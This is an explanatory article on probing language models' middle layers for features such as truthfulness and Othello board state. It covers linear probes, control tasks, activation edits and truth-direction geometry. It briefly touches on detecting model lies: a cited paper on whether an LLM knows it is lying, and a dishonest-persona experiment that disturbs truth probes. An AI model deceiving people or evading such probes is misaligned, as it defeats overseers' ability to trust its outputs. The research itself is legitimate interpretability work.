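# Why language models form features such as truthfulness and board state in their middle layers

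## Layers, features and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. Only the top of the stack produces the prediction, but researchers have found that properties of the text can often be read from layers well below it. A simple classifier applied to a layer near the middle can distinguish true statements from false ones. In a model trained on lists of moves from a board game, such a classifier can identify what is on each square, although the model has never received a picture of the board. Some of these properties are harder to read from the last layer than from the middle ones.

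This does not settle which layers such features arise in, whether later layers carry them forward, or why a network trained only to predict the next token forms them there. The answers depend on what it means to "read" a property from a layer, so this section first explains what a probe measures.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

The computation inside a transformer forms a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Every cell holds a vector: 512 numbers in a small model that plays the board game Othello, 5,120 in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Follow one column from bottom to top, and the successive vectors are the residual stream at that position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as two additions. With $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position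 $i$ after layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The new state is the old state plus an attention output and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) output. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head gives a weight to position $i$ and to every earlier position, forms the weighted sum of their vectors, passes that sum through a learned matrix and adds the result at position $i$, so no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then a second linear map. In practice, both attention and the MLP work on a rescaled copy of the vector, but the equations omit this rescaling.

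The unembedding, at the top of the model, is a matrix that turns the last vector in a column into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it or later contributions become so large that it is negligible by comparison. A feature therefore needs no special mechanism to persist, though its fading does need an explanation.

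### Features as directions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, a vector $v$ whose dot product with the state $x$ is large when the property holds and small when it does not. They call this the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits it into two claims, that the network represents features linearly and that it can access them linearly. The first can be true without the second. A state could be an exact sum of feature directions, but a linear readout could still fail to recover the features if the network stores so many directions that they interfere with one another.

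The standard reader is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it for image classifiers, and the formula has not changed since:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the state at one layer and one position, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's only learned parameters. A researcher runs the model over labelled inputs, stores $h$ for each, fits $W$ and $b$ with the model frozen, and scores the probe on held-out inputs. The researcher then repeats this at the next layer with a new probe. With two classes, the probe reduces to one direction and a threshold along it. The fitting problem is convex, so no probe gets stuck in a bad local optimum, and differences between layers do not come from luck in the optimisation. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network,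 a fitting comparison because taking the readings does not change the network.

One good reason to use a linear probe, even though a bigger classifier would score higher, is that every attention head and every MLP begins with a linear map of the state it receives. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* describes a next layer with $d_2$ neurons as $d_2$ linear probes. The next layer could therefore pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read, but a probe's success doesn't show that the layer does so.

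### Onset, peak and persistence

Saying that truth or board state "lives in the middle layers" can involve up to three claims: the feature becomes readable before the last layer, it stays readable in the layers after that, and it becomes less readable near the end. Each needs its own evidence, and the second and third are competing claims about any one feature. A probe with over 90% accuracy at layer 10 of 32 doesn't show whether the feature is readable at layer 31. High accuracy at every later layer does show that the feature stays readable, but it is weak evidence that those layers use the feature, because the residual stream carries information forward by default. Falling accuracy might mean that the network has overwritten the feature, or only that it has re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

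A feature's onset is the first layer where a probe for it passes a stated accuracy. Its peak is the layer where the probe is most accurate. Its persistence is the number of layers after the onset for which the feature stays readable.

Under the first definition, the onset layer depends on the stated accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on an eight-layer Othello model to label every square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. At the eight depths they probed, numbered $x^0$ to $x^7$, accuracy was 90.9, 94.8, 97.2, 98.3, 99, 99.4, 99.6 and 99.5%. The onset is therefore $x^0$ with a threshold of 90%, $x^2$ with 95%, $x^4$ with 99% and $x^6$ with 99.5%. These accuracies are per square, so 99% still leaves about 0.6 squares wrong on average on a 64-square board, and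 requiring a fully correct board will make the onset later again.

An onset layer is close to meaningless without its threshold and baseline, especially in comparisons between papers. A 90% accuracy threshold sets a different standard for truth, where guessing gives 50%, than for a board, where guessing the most likely content of each square already gives more than 50%.

The drop in probe accuracy from 99.6% to 99.5% at the end of the Othello curve is not evidence that the board-state feature fades. When accuracy is near 100%, it also no longer reflects how much of the hidden state a feature takes up. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) therefore reverses the regression and reconstructs the hidden state from the features. It finds that word-level features account for more of the variance than syntactic ones, which ordinary probe scores could not show.

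In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio probed in 2016, accuracy peaked in the last layers. In ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. But those probes predicted the same label that the network was trained to output. A language model doesn't output truth or board state, so its architecture gives no reason why probe accuracy for them must peak at the end. Features can also follow different curves within one model. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that probe accuracy in an Othello model rose with depth. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found features linked to whether a disc can still be flipped, and these appeared mostly in layers 2 to 4 of 8, with some variation between random seeds.

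### Why a rising score need not mean new information

A linear probe's accuracy can rise across layers because the network is gathering information, but often the information was already there in a form the probe could not use.

In a simple example, one token carries a bit $a$ and the next carries a bit $b$. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The property of interest is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. The probe reads the residual stream at the second position, which has three coordinates in this example and starts as $(0, b, 0)$. This state contains no information about the XOR, because the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $b$.

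Now an attention head copies $a$ across, and the state becomes $(a, b, 0)$. This state determines the XOR of $a$ and $b$, but no linear probe can read the XOR from it. A linear probe computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and answers 1 when the result is positive. To match the XOR, its scores for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ must be positive, and its scores for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ must be negative. But each pair of scores adds up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, which can't be both positive and negative. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by computing "$a$ or $b$".

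Then the MLP computes $n = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and writes it into the third coordinate. A linear probe can compute the XOR exactly from $(a, b, n)$ as $a + b - 2n$.

| Stage at position 2 | State | Information about the XOR | What the best linear probe gains over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0, b, 0)$ | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After attention | $(a, b, 0)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
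| After the MLP | $(a, b, n)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The probe's score jumps at the MLP, where no information arrives. At the attention step, where the information does arrive, the score stays flat.

Information theory has a rule about this, the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, so that $X \to Y \to Z$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information and never add any. Alain and Bengio built their case for probes on the contrast: each layer holds at most as much information as the one below, and yet linear classifiers do better on the deeper ones. They illustrated it with a photograph of a lion next to the same kind of data as raw hexadecimal code. The code has the greater information content, but a person on the savannah can use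 only the picture in time.

In a transformer the inequality holds for whole rows of the grid, because all the states at layer $l$ together determine all the states at layer $l+1$. It does not hold within one column, because $x_i^{l}$ depends on the states at earlier positions as well as on $x_i^{l-1}$. This dependence is how the second position in the example went from 0 bits to 1. Most probes of language models read a single position, usually the last token of a statement, so their scores can rise either because attention has brought in information from earlier positions or because the network has made information already there easier for the probe to read.

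It is not obvious how much information attention can still bring in. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two states alike at any layer. If that is right, the state at the last position already identifies the whole prompt at the first layer, so strictly speaking the upper layers cannot add any information about it. But states for different prompts can be very close. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair lay 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle one and 0.620 at the last. A later layer would have to tell prompts apart by differences of that size, starting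 with a linear map.

So mutual information is the wrong measure for comparing layers at different depths. The string "Rome is in France" already contains all the information that a reader who knows geography needs to tell that it is false. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) drew this conclusion about BERT, an earlier transformer. BERT's states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so we know whether they contain that information before any probing. They recommended that researchers study how easily the information can be extracted, and noted that, with one possible exception, nobody had defined ease of extraction precisely.

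The exception was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their definition fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and asks how well the best of them can do:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the loss of the best permitted predictor that does not see $X$, and the difference $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, it is the gain of the best linear probe over the best guess made without $X$, shown in the last column of the table above. Computation can increase usable information. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains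 the sender's plans in full but is useless until someone decrypts it. A linear probe's curve plots how much information a linear classifier could use at each layer. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) points out that this curve can therefore rise from layer to layer while the true mutual information falls.

### Checks on a probe

A probe is a trained model, so its score mixes what the network has computed with what the probe has learned from its own training set. The oldest safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Probes do surprisingly well on such networks. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a 2017 result in which probes on a random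 recurrent network scored 80.7% on the sentiment of film reviews. The paper's own random-feature baseline averaged 57.8% but peaked at 76%, so a single random draw makes a poor baseline.

The injectivity theorem makes it less surprising that probes work on untrained networks. A random network also keeps its input in scrambled form, and a probe with enough examples can exploit that. In recent models, untrained networks score above chance but well below trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in both and reports scores (0.5 is chance) of 0.608 untrained and 0.801 trained for Qwen 3.5-4B, and 0.679 and 0.844 for Mistral 7B. It attributes the above-chance scores of the untrained networks to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projection. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found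 that accuracy was not sensitive enough for comparing trained and random networks. They instead measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the states, a number that rises when the probe is hard to learn, and this clearly separated the two kinds of network.

A control task tests whether a probe has memorised its answers, which an untrained baseline cannot do. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a recurrent language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task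 and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer beat its second on probe accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second layer won on selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. The layer where a probe's results peak can therefore depend on whether researchers subtract a control.

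Pimentel and colleagues rejected the method. They argued that the best probe for measuring how much information a state holds is the most accurate one, however complex, and that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a state that encodes it. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Their argument is sound for measuring information, but comparing layers requires a restricted probe, because the information hardly varies between layers and a sufficiently strong probe would score about the same on all of them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. Control accuracy fell sharply when the same probes ran on a random network, so the control score reflects the network as well as the probe.

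Later work also uses random labels as a control, but assigns them to test for the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to distinguish states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. A probe could score above chance just by detecting the token's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels outscored the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

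Held-out examples from the same dataset are a weak test of a probe, so it is better to train on one kind of data and test on another. Suppose a probe should find $v_1$, but every training example has $v_2 = 0$. On those examples $v_1$ and the XOR of $v_1$ and $v_2$ are identical, so the probe may learn either direction. The two give opposite answers when $v_2 = 1$. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, raised this as a practical danger, because XORs of seemingly unrelated features appeared to be linearly readable in LLaMA-2-13B. The toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) is somewhat reassuring, because its XOR direction was readable only with larger weights, and the usual penalty on large weights steers a probe towards $v_1$.

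The discussion under Marks's post also revealed a simpler problem. Some of his probes scored below 50% on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance. With about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost any labelling. Because the training and test sets came from one small balanced pool, a word that appeared more often in true statements in the training set had to appear more often in false ones in the test set.

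None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe reads. To test this, researchers edit the network's internal state during a run. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream, $x' = x + \alpha v$, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A successful edit shows that some later computation depends on that direction. Deleting a direction and finding that nothing changes is much less conclusive, since the same feature may remain readable along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after a deletion to check whether the feature is really gone.

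## At which layers truth can be read

Researchers probe for truth using statements they have labelled true or false, and the layer at which a probe succeeds depends heavily on which statements they choose. In most of this work, they label sentences in the model's input, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The correctness of the model's own answers is a different property, but the two are easy to confuse because researchers use the same kinds of probe for both.

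### The first truth probes

Burns et al. (2022) looked for truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and finds a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels and a small nonlinear classifier. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not", which a truth detector should handle.

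Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that such probes had found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data. They used fixed templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements: about 1,500 on which country a city is in, 354 on what Spanish words mean, and 1,980 on which of two numbers is larger. For most sets, they also made a matching set of opposite statements by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller", and they joined city statements with "and" and "or". They chose countries for the false city statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones, so a probe can't improve its accuracy by learning that statements ending in "China" tend to be true.

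Likelihood alone does not explain what truth probes detect, even though language models are trained to predict likely text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of the city statements and their log-probability correlate at 0.85. For the negated city statements the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives France the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated.

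They chose their layers by activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. One prompt gives two solved examples and then ends "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored the residual stream at every position and layer. They then ran it on the Chicago prompt, replaced one state with the stored state from the same position and layer, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Repeating this for every position and layer showed where the relevant information was located.

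In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, most cells had little effect. Those that mattered lay over the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the last token of the prompt. The states over the last token already held the answer, since applying the unembedding to them gave words like "true". The states over the end of the statement were the interesting ones because the model had read the whole claim by then but did not yet have to produce an answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark placed these states in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The final version uses the LLaMA-2-13B states over the full stop at layer 15.

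### What their edits changed

Patching swaps a whole state, including everything in it that has nothing to do with truth. To test a single direction, Marks and Tegmark computed the difference between the average state of the true statements and the average state of the false ones,

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

and added $\theta$ to the states over the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They call a probe built on this direction a mass-mean probe. They tested every direction on the Spanish statements, so a direction learned from cities had to work on a new subject. With $PD$ for the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, the effect of an edit on false statements is

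$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

where $PD^{-}$ and $PD^{+}$ are the values for unedited false and true statements and $PD^{-}_{*}$ is the value for edited false ones. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths.

| Training statements and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
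|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction changed the output far more than the logistic regression direction did, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So two probes can agree on nearly every label even when the later layers make much use of only one probe's direction.

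The direction in the last row, learned from likely and unlikely text, classifies truth poorly, but adding it had 70% of the full effect in making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish test set. If so, the edits show that the model's judgment of truth depends on states in these middle layers, but the edits separate truth from likelihood less cleanly than the classification results do.

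### Facts come early, arithmetic and counting late

Marks and Tegmark applied most of their probes at one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate probe at every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), using nine tasks ordered by how many steps it takes to check a statement. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and repeated the work on a smaller Llama and two Gemma models.

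| Task | What a check requires | Example | Where a probe reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | "The city of Boston is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
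| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late, and only partly |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late, and only partly |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late, with a sharp rise |
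| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, with a sharp rise |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, with no clear transition |

The false equations were off by at most 10, so that the errors would not be obvious at a glance. Every probe was linear and read the last token of the statement, and its weights gave the truth direction for its layer. Poulis and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gives 0, which requires as much information about truth as a perfect score.

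A model can solve F3 by checking two facts separately, as in F2, although F3 looks like a counting task. Poulis and colleagues tested this by lengthening the list. Probe scores fell when the list reached three cities and changed little at four and five. A probe trained and tested on F3 scored about 1.0, compared with about 0.75 for F4. The drop comes from having to count rather than from missing facts, since all the factual tasks draw on the same knowledge of where cities are.

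This explains why truth does not appear at any single layer. A model can retrieve the location of Paris in a few layers, but it cannot represent whether 37 + 15 = 52 is true before it has worked out the sum, which earlier research on arithmetic found happens in the middle to late layers. The weak scores on F4 and F5 are harder to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter model may never arrive at a count while processing the list, and then no probe could detect whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues left the link between truth probes and the model's performance on these tasks to future work, so a low score could mean either that the model has no answer or that it has one no linear probe can read.

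### Why an early truth probe fails on "not"

A probe trained on the plain city statements (F0) is nearly perfect from layer 8, so by the usual criterion truth becomes readable there. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the F0 probes from layers 4 to 10 to the negated statements (F1), the AUROC was about 0, which means the probes almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

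A probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together would give a high score to "The city of Paris is in France", which is right, and also to "The city of Paris is not in France", which is wrong. If the training set contains only plain statements, this property always matches truth, so the probe could learn either one. This is a natural example of the problem Marks raised about XORs. Whether a statement is true is the XOR of two simpler properties, whether the names belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". A linear probe can therefore read the truth of both plain and negated statements only after a further nonlinear step in the model.

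Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, had explained the failure on negations by a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The other, $t_P$, separates them correctly for plain statements and the wrong way round for negated ones. Write $\tau = +1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p = +1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The part of the state that depends on truth is then

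$$\tau\,(t_G + p\,t_P)$$

so plain statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. Researchers call $t_P$ the polarity direction, which is slightly misleading, because it doesn't record whether the sentence contains "not". It records whether the sentence would be true with the "not" taken out.

If the two directions are at right angles, with lengths $g$ and $q$, the cosine of the angle between the plain and the negated truth directions is

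$$\frac{g^2 - q^2}{g^2 + q^2}$$

When the polarity direction is much longer than the general direction, this value is close to −1, and a probe trained on plain statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. When the two directions are equally long, the value is 0, and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When the general direction is much longer, the value approaches 1, and the probe works on both plain and negated statements.

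Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance the general and polarity directions each explain at each layer. At layer 7 the polarity direction explains about 0.38 and the general one about 0.09. At layer 12 both explain about 0.33. By layer 16 the general direction explains more, and the polarity direction's share is shrinking. If these shares stand for the squared lengths of the two components, the cosine between the truth axes for plain and negated statements is about −0.62 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive after that. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in their plots of a different model, LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for plain and negated city statements pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then lay at right angles, and finally lined up.

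Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage the computation passes through at that depth, not how models represent truth in general. Their measurements support this. The algebra of the two directions still holds at every layer, but the balance between them changes so much that a study would have found one dominant direction of the wrong kind at layer 7 and one of the right kind at a later layer. Even at layer 12, the two directions' shares of the variance related to truth add up to about two-thirds, so unless the directions overlap, about a third of it lies along neither.

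The first layer at which a probe can read truth in this model depends on what the probe has to get right. It can read the truth of plain facts by layer 8 of 32, but a direction that also handles "not" first appears somewhere between layers 12 and 16.

### Whether later layers keep the direction

The probe at each layer yields a direction, and Poulis and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the directions for every pair of layers. For F0 to F3, the directions differ from one another in the early layers, change sharply in the middle layers, and resemble one another in the late layers. A1 and A2 show a similar change at the layer where probe accuracy jumps. For A3, F4 and F5, the directions change gradually, with no clear break, and do not stabilize.

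The late probes point in similar directions, which is decent evidence that the model carries the truth direction forward once it has formed. Each probe was fitted separately, and two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the residual stream carries each layer's contributions forward by default, so the similarity doesn't show that the late layers use the direction.

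Low cosines are much weaker evidence, and the dissimilarity of the early probes may be overstated. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found pairs of truth probes with a cosine near zero that nevertheless worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Their states had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 200 of them. In the remaining dimensions a probe's weights are close to noise, and noise drags the cosine towards zero. They corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the states vary along it,

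$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

with $w_A$ and $w_B$ the directions of the two probes and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the test states. The corrected measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

There is some evidence that truth becomes less prominent in later layers. Marks and Tegmark reported in the earlier version of their paper that the separation between true and false drops out of the top few principal components there (the directions along which the states vary most). They guessed that these layers shift to representing whatever matters for the next token, but the final version leaves this guess out. A feature can drop out of the top components and stay just as readable if other properties have come to vary more.

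Ying and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their probes, which had to work across different types of truth, did best at intermediate layers in every model tested. For Llama-3.3-70B, the team chose layer 33. The best layer was the same in a base model, trained only to predict text, and in its chat version, trained further as an assistant. After that layer, probe performance fell more sharply in the base models. Poulis and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so the stable results they found in late layers may be partly due to that further training.

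### Asking the model for a verdict

The probes described so far were used on statements that the model processed without being asked to judge them. Poulis and colleagues also put a question ("Is the following correct?") before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the last token.

Asking the question makes truth readable at later layers. Without it, the accuracy of probes for A1 and A2 jumps at a single layer. With it, their accuracy climbs slowly and peaks only in the final layers, and probes for A3 do consistently worse than without it. Probes for F0 to F2 still reach near-perfect accuracy by the middle layers, but accuracy for F3 rises later, and accuracy for F4 and F5 is lower.

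Neither the prompt's extra length nor its new final token, which the probe now reads, causes the delay. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with four unrelated words, "Green table running bright", and kept "Answer:" at the end, the curve looked much as it had without any prompt. A neutral instruction to read the sentence shifted the curve but did not reproduce the question's full effect.

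Including a question in the prompt also changes the truth direction. Probes trained with a question have low cosine similarity to probes trained without one, while probes trained with differently worded questions closely resemble one another. Low cos

 similarity can mislead, so the probes' accuracy is better evidence. Poulis and colleagues applied arithmetic probes trained without a question to states from the prompt with one. Accuracy dropped markedly at the layers where arithmetic truth had first appeared, and the drop was smaller in later layers.

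This seems to conflict with the edits of Marks and Tegmark, who found their directions using statements with no question attached and then used them successfully in prompts that asked for a verdict. The results may differ because Marks and Tegmark shifted the states over the end of the statement, while Poulis and colleagues read the state at the position where the model is about to answer. In a late layer, that state may hold the "yes" or "no" the model is about to produce, as the states over the last token did in the patching experiment. A probe trained on it could be detecting the upcoming answer as much as the truth of the statement.

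With the question in place, probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on F0 to F2, which they had not done without it. Both a shared "yes" or "no" and a more general representation of truth would produce this result, and the probe scores don't show which explanation is right. The gain also varies between models. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on the harder factual tasks to work on the easier ones.

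### How far one direction reaches

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed probes' failure on negated statements to the models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe hardly mattered from Llama-2-13B's chat version upwards. They took this to mean that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes are enough to find a consistent representation when there is one.

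Two things weaken the inference. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar. They also probed only one layer per model, the one where the averages for true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, counting from zero. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found the polarity direction and the general direction evenly matched at that layer or an adjacent one. At that point, a probe trained on plain statements should be close to chance on negated ones. Some of the 8B model's failures may therefore be due to the choice of layer rather than the model's ability. Ability could still matter if more capable models complete the change at a smaller fraction of their depth. Testing this would require running the negation test at every layer of every model.

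In a control on one topic, probes of an untrained Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, while every probe of the trained model scored 1.0. Untrained networks can help a probe a good deal on some tasks, but apparently very little on this one.

Beyond negation, the probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple statements also worked above chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions, and on trivia. On the exam questions, they even did better than probes trained on exam questions. Their accuracy was still far from perfect, and Poulis and colleagues think the number of steps explains the shortfall. Their F0 probe works well on F1 and F2 but does worse once the task requires counting. Training on harder tasks doesn't help. A probe trained on F3 scores about 0.6 on F4, and one trained on A2 scores about 0.65 on A3.

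Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth instead of the difficulty, using statements that are true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true within a work of fiction ("Peter Pan can fly"), and true as moral judgements. A probe trained on any one type in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the others. So a single direction covers more than geography and vocabulary, and it also applies to statements that are true only in fiction.

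The truth direction failed when the user's expectations changed. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true and false statements as its output. Because the user had asked for false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user would score near 1. The truth probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, so the instruction disturbed the direction without simply flipping it.

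When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them, including this one. They therefore argue that truth directions form a spectrum, from fully general ones to ones that work for a single domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture. To isolate the two ends, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains and erased its direction from the states. Once the shared directions were gone, they could still find directions that classified one domain accurately but were near chance on every other.

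How well a probe transfers, which both sides commonly cite as evidence, therefore does not settle whether truth has a general direction or domain-specific ones. A general direction may exist even if a probe fails to transfer, because the training data may not have singled it out, and domain-specific directions may exist alongside a general one that transfers well. But a general direction is also rather easy to find, since a linear classifier in 8,192 dimensions has a lot of freedom. One direction that fits several datasets could be a sum of separate features that the model does not use as a single feature. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, partly because steering with the general direction failed to improve the model's answers, while steering with most of the domain-specific ones helped slightly.

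### When the probe and the answer disagree

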